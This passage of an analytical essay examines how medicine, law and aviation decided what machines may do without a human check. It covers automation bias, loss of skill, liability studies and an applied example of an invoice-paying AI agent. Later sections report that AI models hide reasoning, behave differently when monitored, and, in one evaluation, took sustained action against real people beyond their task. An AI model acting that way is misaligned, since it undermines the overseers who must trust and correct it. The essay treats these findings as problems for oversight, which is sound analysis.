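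In law, controlled trials have mostly used students and graded their finished work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly. A later trial tested two newer tools, one that searched legal sources and one "reasoning" model. Students did better work with AI on four of six tasks (Michigan Law, 2025). *Legal AI past the productivity question* (AI World, 2026) adds that work done with the search tool contained about as many invented statements as work done without AI, but the reasoning model introduced new ones, which count as escaped errors because the students handed them in.

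In 2026 a trial with about 100 law students compared using AI from the start with using it only to revise a finished draft. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI from the start did better later, even when working without it. Using AI only for revision was riskier, as the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports that students who had written strong analyses sometimes made them worse by accepting the AI's changes.

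None of this gives a miss rate for practising lawyers, and neither do courts' records of invented citations.

### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge foresaw many of these difficulties in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the parts they do not know how to automate. They also ask the operator to watch the machine, although people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes.

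When the machine fails, an operator who is out of practice has to take over, probably in an unusual situation that calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person cannot check that decision in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

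Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying had held up fairly well, even though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that the computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots need these skills to notice when the automation is wrong.

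In an earlier simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1998), pilots shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire message, although other instruments contradicted the message. Some later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

The clearest medical evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and nobody knows whether the decline lasts. Trials have found that AI raises detection while it is in use, so patients may still gain overall, but the result is a concern for hospitals that rely on doctors to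 manage when the software fails.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan drew on evidence of this kind and examined 41 policies. He argued that they rest on what Wilson and colleagues quote as "an uninterrogated assumption", that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people cannot, requiring oversight does harm by reassuring the public, helping agencies adopt flawed algorithms, and giving them an employee to blame when something goes wrong.

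Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

A checker who misses 60% of errors still catches 40%, which lowers the error rate in the earlier example from 2% to 1.2%. Such a check is better than none only if the checker changes few correct answers to wrong ones and the organisation would have used the same software without the check. Green worries that the promise of a human check gets bad software approved.

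Another defence of human checking is that it makes a named person answerable for errors. Judges can fine a lawyer who files an invented citation, and the threat presumably makes other lawyers more careful. Such penalties work well for errors that a careful person could have caught, but they are unfair, and probably useless as a deterrent, when the checker could not realistically have seen the mistake.

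Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable but proposes redesigning oversight rather than abandoning it, for example by making decisions collectively and requiring overseers to justify what they do. The European Union's AI Act requires less. Human overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the Pakistani trial suggests that awareness does not prevent it.

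Green's argument is persuasive against rules that merely require a person to be present. For example, California's guidance that lawyers must review all AI outputs came with no evidence about how many errors lawyers catch. The argument is weaker where a study has measured how well people and AI perform together, as the MASAI trial did for breast screening.

### Separate roles for doctor and machine

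Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research think radiologists and AI should stop working together on the same task. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025).

They propose three ways to divide the work. AI could go first, for example by summarising the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist could go first and leave the AI to write the report. Or a department could allocate whole cases, with AI handling some alone, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest. A hospital might use different arrangements at different times of day.

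Allocating cases would include rule-out, in which the software clears some films without a human check. This may be acceptable if the software is very accurate on those films and the human check was weak anyway. The other two arrangements reduce AI's influence on the radiologist's judgment but do not remove it. For example, a summary that leaves out a previous cancer could mislead a radiologist as badly as a missing mark on the image. Rajpurkar and Topol made the proposal in an editorial and want hospitals to test it in pilot programmes.

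The effect on training could be large. Trainees learn to search an image by doing it without help, and they lose that practice if software flags a collapsed lung before they look. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that when a hospital is teaching, the doctor should read the image before the AI's result is shown. But if AI cleared most normal films, trainees would see much less of the harmless variation between healthy people, which they need to know to recognise disease. A department would have to set aside normal films for them, which would use up some of the time it had saved.

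### Making the check stronger

The most direct remedy is for people to record their own answer before they see the machine's. The software then cannot influence that answer, and a third person can review any disagreement. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a screening programme that used AI only after two radiologists had judged a mammogram normal. The programme found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls.

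People who form their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer can still defer to it afterwards, as some law students did when revising. Independent reading also saves no reading time, though hospitals often buy software to save time. A faster version compares the radiologist's finished report with the software's findings and raises an alert only if they disagree.

Planted test cases would directly measure how often checkers catch errors. Airport security already uses them, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A radiology department could occasionally show a known cancer with the software's mark removed and count how often radiologists found it. If they missed 40 out of 100, the true miss rate would probably lie between 30% and 50%. Without planted cases, if the software is wrong 2% of the time, collecting 100 errors would take about 5,000 cases, and someone would have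 to identify the errors.

Obvious planted cases would make the check look better than it is, and frequent ones would keep readers more alert than usual. The department must make sure that a fictional result never reaches a patient's record.

Override rates are easier to collect, since the computer can count how often a person changes the machine's answer. Sánchez proposes tracking them as a safety indicator but notes that nobody has validated the idea. The rate does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose that software writes 10,000 reports, 200 of which are wrong, and two radiologists each change 200 reports. Both have an override rate of 2%, even if one corrects 160 errors and spoils 40 good reports while the other corrects 40 and spoils 160.

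A very low override rate is more informative, because the share of errors a checker catches cannot exceed the override rate divided by the machine's error rate. If the software makes errors in 200 of 10,000 reports and a radiologist changes only 10 reports, the radiologist has caught at most 5% of the errors. The department can calculate this limit without knowing which reports were wrong, provided it has a reliable estimate of how often the software fails on the department's own patients.

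Warnings and appeals to responsibility are the easiest measures to introduce but seem to be the least effective. In a Boston University experiment described in Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students checked the summaries more often, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked the mathematics. In Mosier and colleagues' experiment, pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more, but telling pilots they would have to account for it made no clear difference.

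## Why the lines fell where they did

Each of the eight disputes produced a line between what a machine may do alone and what still needs a professional. The lines differ a good deal, sometimes within one profession. As of early December 2026, they were as follows.

| Dispute | What the machine may decide | Who could permit it | Human approval | Uncertain cases | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
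| Cervical smears (US) | File up to 25% of slides as normal, unread | FDA | Rule approval for filed slides | A screener reads the slide | The laboratory |
| Blood and tissue (US) | Release blood results that pass set rules; no tissue diagnoses | Accreditor and laboratory director for blood; federal government for tissue | Rule approval for blood, case sign-off for tissue | Staff review the result | Laboratory director for blood, signing pathologist for tissue |
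| Chest X-rays | Report clearly normal films in Europe; none in the US | European certifiers; FDA | Rule approval in Europe, case sign-off in the US | A radiologist reads the film | Unclear for unread films, otherwise the radiologist |
| Breast screening (Europe) | Report clearly normal mammograms, if a national programme agrees | Certifiers, then national programmes | Rule approval for cleared films | At least one radiologist reads the film | Unclear for unread films, otherwise the radiologists |
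| Legal advice to the public | Advise freely in England; mostly give information and fill in forms in the US | Parliament; state courts and legislatures | Often none; a lawyer approves LegalZoom's templates | The user decides whether to see a lawyer | Disputed in the US; named solicitors at Garfield |
| Court filings and judgments | Draft, but not file or rule | Courts | Case sign-off | The lawyer or judge decides | The person who signs |
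| Airline crews | Run systems that a flight engineer once watched, but not replace a second pilot | FAA and EASA | Two pilots monitor | The pilots decide | Airline and crew |
| Aircraft systems | Order a climb or descent; land in fog or an emergency | FAA and EASA, with ICAO on procedures | Approval of the design in advance | Pilots take over if there is time | Manufacturer for the design, crew for their response |

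Laboratories and hospitals often use AI less than these permissions allow. There are several competing explanations for why the permissions differ, but none fits every row.

### Measured performance

AutoPap is the strongest example supporting the view that regulators follow the evidence. The FDA's advisers backed it for first-line screening only after its maker returned with new data. Citeline reported that the company called the results statistically "superior" to current practice. The task had not changed, so the new data are the most likely reason the advisers changed their position.

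Hologic's Genius system is newer and more capable, yet it is not allowed to file any slide unread, so performance does not explain the restriction. Part of the reason may be that the FDA rules on the use a company applies for, and a company that asks only to assist a screener has less to prove. Some lines may therefore depend on the use a manufacturer chose to apply for, regardless of what its product could do.

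Legal software was allowed on much less evidence. Texas legislators legalized programs like Quicken Family Lawyer without asking anyone to test the wills the programs produced.

### Too little time for a person to act

When two airliners are 35 seconds from meeting, nobody has time to get a second opinion. The lack of time explains why pilots must obey a collision advisory even when it contradicts a controller's instruction, and why some landing systems stay in control after a fault close to the ground. Pilots still fly the collision-avoidance manoeuvre in the direction the system selects, unless the autopilot can fly it.

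Blood laboratories had no such emergency. In Çanakkale, automatic release saved only minutes, which is useful but hardly rules out having a person check the results. Designers also sometimes rely on people even when time is short, as Boeing did when it counted on pilots to correct a fault in MCAS within seconds.

### Shortage of practitioners

Managers in English radiology often talk about staff shortages. Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2024) observed meetings about introducing AI for *The AI of the Beholder* and interviewed 40 people in the field, many of them connected with the National Health Service's breast screening programme. The interviewees were 16 front-line practitioners, 8 managers who were also clinicians, and 16 leaders, meaning academics and officers of professional bodies. A manager who directed a screening programme said AI was gaining momentum because of "the workforce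 crisis". If a machine read some of the mammograms, staff would have more time for work it could not do.

Managers who wanted the software still lacked the authority to drop a human reader. One of them hoped for a national directive requiring hospitals to use AI, so that nobody could block it locally out of ego.

In law, Colorado's promise not to prosecute fits the shortage explanation, since it covers tools for people who have no lawyer. But such people are common all over the United States, so the shortage cannot explain why Colorado's regulator was the first to adopt a general policy of this kind. Professional power also contributes to the shortage, because bars restrict who may give legal help.

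### The practitioner body's legal power

Professional bodies without legal power kept more work than one that had it, so legal power did not settle these disputes. The North Carolina State Bar had enforcement powers, and LegalZoom agreed to have a local lawyer review its templates. The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America cannot forbid a product, but the American position on chest films is still the one they asked for in 2020. The pilots' union ALPA cannot set the minimum crew, which is still two pilots.

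The College of American Pathologists is harder to explain this way. Its accreditation checklist gives it influence over laboratories, and it used that influence to let software release results under certain conditions.

Who holds legal power seems to predict the conditions placed on a machine's decisions better than it predicts whether the machine may decide. Product regulators such as the FDA ask for trials, and an accreditor asks each laboratory to test its own rules. Courts want a named person they can punish. Texas legislators, who in this case had no laboratories to inspect or lawyers to discipline, required only a warning to the customer. A company that wants a machine to decide alone would benefit from finding out who holds the power before it collects evidence.

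### Liability and the mock jurors

Liability is a good explanation for why lawyers still sign court filings, since a judge can fine the lawyer who signed. Radiologists describe their reports in similar terms. Lombi and Rossero (2023) interviewed 12 Italian radiologists between July and December 2021 for *How artificial intelligence is reshaping the autonomy and boundary work of radiologists*. One said that whoever signs must answer to patients and judges: "I can never make the excuse: 'But, the computer told me'".

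Blood tests do not fit so well. A laboratory can be sued over a wrong potassium result, and laboratories release thousands of them unread.

Liability may have more effect on what radiologists do with a machine's answer than on whether they see it. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after treatment came late. The researchers randomly gave participants one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had AI, whether the AI found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study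 finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI calls normal that are abnormal. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is close to perfect, and that they sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they learn it isn't.

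Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up that varied when the radiologist read the scan. The team gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, with an AI that had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75% of participants said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. The gap was about 22 points, but if the two groups were equal in size, chance alone means the true gap could be anywhere from 11 to 33. Reading the scan first without the AI also protects a radiologist's judgment from automation bias, so the legal and medical incentives agree here, though the extra reading takes time.

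An older experiment on treatment decisions also suggests that doctors are fairly safe legally when they follow AI advice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that legal scholars showed each of 2,000 American adults one of four cases, in which AI recommended standard or unusual care and a doctor accepted or rejected it. Even doctors who accepted unusual advice were probably at less legal risk than many people think.

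Together these results suggest that American doctors have a legal reason to defer to software when it flags a problem. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, said this leads to needless tests and worry for patients. Radiologists might keep the formal power to overrule the software but seldom dare to use it.

The experiments are less informative about rule-out because a radiologist had looked at the scan in every version, and jurors might react quite differently to a hospital that had nobody look. Mock jurors also do not hear days of expert testimony, and most real malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury.

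### Income and status

Pilots once won a fourth cockpit seat for a colleague with no meaningful duties, which is hard to explain by safety. Income also helps to explain the order in which medicine gave up work to automation. AutoPap took over slides that cytotechnologists had been reading, and autoverification took over checks that laboratory staff often made. Senior pathologists lost little of their own work to either. Radiologists, by contrast, read normal films themselves, and some American breast radiologists earn much of their pay from doing so.

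Collision avoidance is the exception, because ALPA had asked for warnings that pilots would have to follow. Pilots gave up some authority in the cockpit in exchange for protection from collisions. No pilot lost a job as a result, so the example is stronger evidence against status as an explanation than against income.

The wish to protect income can also lead a profession to welcome a machine, as it did in law. Faulconbridge and colleagues studied mid-sized English law and accounting firms between 2018 and 2020, using 85 interviews and 876 articles and reports. Junior lawyers had been searching contracts by hand for troublesome clauses, and the firms gave much of this work to software without resistance. "It's basically admin, it's not being a lawyer," one law firm's innovation manager said. Lawyers continued to claim judgment calls and advice as their own work.

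They then used the software to sell a new service. A firm could now review all of a client's supplier contracts, some of them decades old, and warn of risks before they caused trouble. Few clients would have paid a lawyer to read every contract. According to a summary of the study by the Journal of Management Studies, firms also hired data scientists to help provide such services.

A law firm has a reason to hand work to AI if it can sell the time it saves, but a radiologist who is paid per film has a reason to keep the work. So how a profession is paid may matter more than how much it cares about money. The interviews took place before language models could draft advice, so they cannot show whether lawyers would be as relaxed about losing the work they kept for themselves.

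Radiologists disagree about what they stand to lose. The front-line staff in Scarbrough and colleagues' study thought AI would intrude on their decisions and make patients anxious by causing extra recalls. Leaders of the profession expected it to remove dull tasks and raise radiology's standing, though one also spoke of "protecting people's roles and jobs". One practitioner pointed out that staff had to read 5,000 mammograms a year to keep up their skills, and asked where the other 2,500 would come from if a machine took half. This is a reasonable worry about competence, and it is also an argument for keeping the work. We cannot tell the two motives apart from an interview, and the practitioner may not have distinguished them either.

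Most of the Italian radiologists worried about other doctors using AI to read scans without them, not about the AI itself. One had warned a clinician against becoming a "DIY-radiologist". In Abbott's terms, their competitor was still another occupation, which now had better equipment. Lombi and Rossero recruited from departments that were already testing AI and had trouble finding sceptics, so their sample probably makes the profession look calmer than it was.

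Avnoon and Oliver (2023), in *Nothing new under the sun*, found four attitudes to AI in radiologists' academic publications. Radiologists disputed AI's abilities, but they also proposed to cooperate with AI experts, to treat AI as one more tool under their authority, and to make radiology part of the field of AI. A profession with so many positions can later claim to have favoured almost any outcome. Publications are also public arguments, and daily work may look different. *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*, a study of two Danish hospitals, found that staff were learning when to trust, question or override the software. If so, radiologists could come to claim checking the software as their own work.

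### Too few cases to choose a winner

Eight disputes are too few to test six explanations reliably, because six explanations that are each true or false of a dispute can combine in 64 ways. The disputes are also not independent. The FDA decided several of the medical questions, radiologists argued over two kinds of image at once, and pilots' unions took part in both aviation disputes. A different choice of cases might make a different explanation look strong.

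These occupations are all licensed, so they have a reserved task to defend and somebody to complain to. Unlicensed occupations may have to fight over what AI may decide almost entirely in the workplace. Most of the evidence comes from rich countries. Where there is no radiologist within a day's travel, the choice may be between an X-ray that no radiologist reads and no X-ray at all, and the shortage could then outweigh every other factor.

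Several of the lines are also still moving, so an explanation that fits them now could be wrong within a year. In December 2026, Vara's certificate was three months old, and California's highest court had not yet ruled on the state bar's proposed comments about AI.

### Clearing the normal and declaring the abnormal

In medicine, machines are mostly allowed to clear normal cases, while people make the adverse findings. AutoPap, ChestLink and Vara's software follow this pattern. It might seem less safe than the reverse, because a doctor will normally examine a patient whom software wrongly flags as ill, while a patient it wrongly clears goes home.

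Numbers from German breast screening help explain why the lines fell where they did. Two radiologists read each examination, which makes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women. Vara's software tagged about 567 of every 1,000 examinations as normal, so clearing those without a radiologist reading them would save about 1,134 readings. Radiologists recalled only 42 women per 1,000, so letting software make those recalls alone would save 84 readings, not counting the time spent discussing cases.

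The adverse finding is also much less reliable, because the disease is rare. Of the 42 women recalled, 36 did not have cancer. Among films tagged normal, radiologists found 1.7 cancers in 10,000. A programme that automated its recalls would therefore save little work, and would do so in the part of screening where reconsidering a finding is most useful.

The pattern has exceptions even in medicine. LumineticsCore can refer a patient for suspected eye disease, and laboratory software can release a blood sugar result in the diabetic range. In both cases, a doctor still decides on treatment afterward.

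Law has no obvious equivalent of a normal scan. A ruling in favour of one side goes against the other, which may be one reason courts have kept judgments for people. The nearest equivalent is document review, in which software sets aside emails that seem irrelevant and a lawyer reads the rest.

Aviation does break the pattern. A collision avoidance system stays silent while all is well and gives orders when it detects danger, and Garmin's Autoland takes over because something seems to have gone wrong. But the same comparison of costs can explain both fields. Ignoring any errors that the person adds, letting a machine act alone is worthwhile when

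q × s × h < w + c,

where q is the chance that the machine's finding is wrong, s is the share of wrong findings that a person would catch, h is the harm from acting on one, w is the harm from waiting for a person, and c is the cost of the check. For a normal mammogram, q is tiny and the checks add up to most of the work. For a collision advisory, w can be two aircraft full of people, while a needless climb usually does little harm.

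MCAS failed this comparison. A false sensor reading could make it push the aircraft into the ground, but Boeing underestimated the harm from a wrong action because it assumed that pilots would undo the movement in time.

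## What carries over to general-purpose AI systems

AutoPap could only rank smears, whereas a general-purpose AI system can read email, write programs and operate other software, including a company's online banking. The professions' experience with narrow machines may still help in deciding what such a system should do unsupervised, but the argument from narrow machines to general-purpose ones has weak points.

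### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lasting delegations to machines have tended to share four features: a bounded task, errors that somebody measured against later outcomes, a fallback for uncertain cases, and someone able to withdraw permission.
2. These features helped to keep the delegations safe.
3. They would do the same for general-purpose systems.
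4. Organisations should therefore let such a system act without approval of each action only where all four are present.

Autoverification fits the first premise well, because the software releases only results that pass set rules and sends the rest to staff, and the laboratory can suspend it. Legal document software does not fit, because Texas has allowed it since 1999 without anyone measuring how many of the wills it produced were faulty.

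That exception is also a problem for the second premise, because it shows that a delegation can last without being safe. Faults in a will usually come to light after the customer has died, so few customers complain. Better support for the premise comes from how each feature reduces risk. A bounded task has fewer ways to go wrong, for instance, and a fallback catches some of the cases the machine handles badly. Boeing's MCAS had a narrow task and a regulator that could ground the aircraft, but the lack of an adequate fallback for a faulty sensor contributed to two crashes.

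The third premise is the most doubtful, and it depends on the job.

### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer receives 2,000 invoices a month and has an AI agent process them. The agent compares each invoice with the order and the warehouse's delivery record, then tells the bank to pay.

The company first has to set the limits of the task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights. Here the agent might read invoices and orders, judge whether they match, use the accounting program, and release payments to approved suppliers. It should not be able to change a supplier's bank details. Otherwise a thief could email the company, claim that a supplier had moved banks, and collect the next payment. The company should enforce this limit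 in the accounting and banking software, because the agent could misread or fail to follow a written instruction.

With limits like these, the agent is similar to autoverification software. But companies want general-purpose agents partly to handle awkward invoices, such as one with no order number or one for 100 boxes when only 90 arrived. The agent needs more powers to resolve those, and each new power loosens the limits. To keep the task bounded, the company has to give up some of the agent's generality.

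Errors are easier to measure here than in medicine, though complaints are a poor measure because suppliers often keep quiet when they are overpaid. The company would have to check a random sample of payments against what suppliers delivered. By the rule of three, 3,000 checked payments with no mistakes would show that the error rate is probably below one in 1,000. The company handles that many invoices in six weeks, whereas a breast screening programme has to wait years for missed cancers to appear.

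Fraud makes this figure less reassuring. A thief who finds wording that gets a false invoice paid will use it again the next day, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance because software missed the last one. Last month's error rate is therefore of little help in predicting how often a new trick will succeed.

For the fallback, the company can send some invoices to a clerk. The earlier comparison of costs gives a rough idea of which ones. Suppose that 0.2% of the agent's payments are wrong, a clerk would catch 60% of these, the whole sum is lost if nobody does, and each check costs £5. Delay costs almost nothing, so a check is worthwhile when

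0.002 × 0.60 × amount > £5,

which is true of invoices above about £4,200. If the clerk sees that the agent has marked an invoice "matched" and therefore catches only 30% of the errors, the threshold rises to about £8,300. The formula would then recommend checking fewer invoices, when the sensible response is to improve the check, for example by hiding the agent's answer until the clerk has compared the documents.

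A thief who learned the threshold would send invoices for £4,000, so the company also needs a daily limit on the total of unchecked payments. With a limit of £50,000, at most 12 such invoices could get through each day.

A finance director can withdraw an AI agent's permission in minutes by cancelling its access to the bank. But suppliers still need to be paid, and a company that has dismissed its clerks may keep a faulty agent running because it has no other way to make the payments.

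The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has itself had to withdraw permission from AI agents. During one of its cybersecurity tests, agents with internet access went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering its test design. A research institute can postpone experiments for some weeks, but a company that owes money to hundreds of suppliers cannot postpone its payments for that long.

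With enough care, a payments agent can have all four features, but an agent told to "run the purchasing department" probably cannot, because nobody could list in advance what it might do or agree afterwards on which of its decisions were mistakes.

### Software developers, who have no licence to defend

Software developers are a useful contrast to the licensed professions because they have no legal monopoly to protect. For *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models split the written answers of 448 developers into 1,535 responses about particular tasks and labeled each with the highest level of autonomy the developer would accept. Two researchers recoded a sample and largely agreed with the models.

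In 74% of responses, developers wanted to sign off on each case or give AI an even smaller role. In 10% they accepted AI that decides and acts unless they veto it, and in 16% they accepted full automation.

Most developers therefore wanted to keep the final say, although no licensing law gave it to them. This weakens the idea that professionals ask for sign-off only to protect a monopoly, but it doesn't rule out self-interest, since developers also have jobs and pride in their work. The odds of giving up sign-off were 22% lower for each standard deviation increase in how much a developer identified with a task. Demanding tasks raised those odds by 20%. One developer who loved coding would accept full automation because "there is simply too much work to do". Feeling accountable made developers less willing to let AI produce the work in the first place.

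The measured traits and task types explain only about 7% of the variation in the main model. Adding unexplained differences between individual developers brings this to 49%, so two colleagues with the same job may set quite different limits on AI.

The kind of task also mattered. Developers allowed AI less autonomy in designing systems than in writing code, and least in work such as mentoring and communication. They allowed more in testing, code review and security, though many still wanted to approve the result. This is a little worrying, because testing and review are how a team catches AI's coding mistakes. If similar models write and test a program, they may miss the same fault.

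The survey measured the preferences of 448 developers at one company that sells AI tools, under 6% of those invited. Developers may be less cautious in practice. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, but this doesn't show how much of that code a person reads before it goes into use.

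Developers also have little power to enforce their preferences. A lawyer can cite court rules when refusing to file an unread AI draft, but a developer who refuses to approve unread code may have no similar rule to cite and may be under pressure from a manager to meet a deadline. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that unless companies set these boundaries deliberately, the tools' default settings will determine them. Software companies can at least undo many mistakes by restoring the previous version, which may be one reason they have been able to delegate so quickly.

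### Models that behave differently when monitored

AutoPap ranked a slide the same way whether it came from a trial or from routine work. Medical device regulators could assume that a machine would behave the same in testing and in use, but overseers of general-purpose AI cannot assume this of the systems they oversee.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often have a second language model monitor an agent by reading its actions, the reasoning it writes out as it works, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In May, AISI had warned of such a decline in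 a report that drew on 25 expert interviews.

Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and in tests they are better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when explicitly told to. They also sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. AISI had no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

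If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its error rate will be lower in testing than in real use, which makes planted test cases less reliable. The payments agent might handle a planted invoice with unusual care if something about the invoice showed that it was a test.

Checking payments afterwards avoids part of this problem. If the company draws its random sample only after the money has gone, the agent cannot tell from an invoice whether the payment will be checked, so it cannot be careful with the sampled payments alone. This works for mistakes the company can tolerate a few times, but only a limit at the bank can prevent a single transfer from emptying the account.

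The loss of readable reasoning matters less for payments than for many other jobs, because the bank records where the money went whatever the agent wrote about it. But an agent doing AI safety research, one of the high-stakes settings AISI mentions, could weaken an experiment through a series of choices that each look reasonable. A monitor that saw only those choices might find nothing wrong.

### Checkers who could not do the task themselves

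The American College of Radiology's "qualified end-user" must be able to interpret the images without AI. A clerk checking supplier payments can meet a similar standard. As AI systems take on harder work, some of the people who approve that work will not meet this standard, because they could not have written the program or done the analysis themselves.

Others will lose the skill through long reliance on AI. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend deliberate spending on training to maintain it. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who keep the job title but can no longer follow what they approve, though their survey did not measure this.

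One reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they work. Formal proofs are a stronger example. An AI system can write a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a small, well-tested program can then check it line by line. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if no person could have found the proof or has read it.

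The reply is correct, and it removes much of the difficulty for mathematics and some software. But somebody must still confirm that the proven property is the one people need. Suppose an AI system proves that the payment program never pays the same invoice twice. If the program identifies invoices by their number, it will pay a supplier again for an invoice resubmitted under a new number, and the proof will still be valid. The person who approves the definition of "the same invoice" needs to understand invoices but not the proof. This is rule approval, with a much better guarantee than usual that the machine follows the rule.

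Formal proof works only where people can state exactly what they want. Nobody can write a theorem for whether a supplier's excuse for a late delivery is fair, and a proof could not settle whether a real case supports a lawyer's argument.

### What the proposals would add

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to deal with risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. The requirement applies to medical devices only from August 2028. Paying suppliers is probably not a high-risk use under the Act, so the requirement might not apply to the manufacturer's agent. Where it does apply, a company could appoint an overseer who meets the formal requirements but catches few errors.

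Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three layers of oversight. In the payments example, a clerk would stop individual payments, a systems manager would look for patterns across thousands of them and change the limits, and a compliance officer would check that the company was following the law and its contracts. The framework also includes a template, which its designers filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for hiring showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That was useful to learn, but nobody has tested whether organisations that use the template have fewer accidents.

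The framework mainly concerns real-time oversight, which Gaube and colleagues accept may be infeasible when many agents work together. People might need to set limits on such systems before using them, as they did with autoverification and AutoPap.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry that would list each AI agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Existing technical standards can establish that an agent is genuine and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. Under the proposal, software would check what the agent does against its legal authority at the time, which could be revoked. The agent would have no rights or debts of its own, so its legal position would be more like a registered car's than a company's.

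Ordinary law can already deal with the simple cases. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If a manufacturer's agent pays the wrong supplier, the manufacturer is the obvious party to hold responsible. A registry would help more when a deal between agents from several companies goes wrong. But a thief has no reason to register an agent honestly, though companies could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system among its limits, and they have not yet tested the system in practice.

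These proposals mostly concern the organisations that use AI, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concentrates on the companies that build it. He outlines American legislation that consists of risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing their own successors), and a slower pace of development at the frontier. He calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable.

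The professions never had to deal with a machine that could help design its replacement. But frequent software updates have already made errors harder to measure in breast screening. Faster AI development would make this worse, while a slower pace would give people more time to find one version's faults before the next arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei likewise wanted capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

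Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability would be enough on its own. Liability works reasonably well for a misdirected payment, where the victim and the loss are known, but it would do little to deter a disaster whose losses exceeded everything the company owned.

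### Who could act as the practitioner body?

Every dispute in medicine, law and aviation involved an organisation of practitioners who knew the work and could argue about what a machine should do. General-purpose AI has no obvious equivalent, because it does parts of so many jobs.

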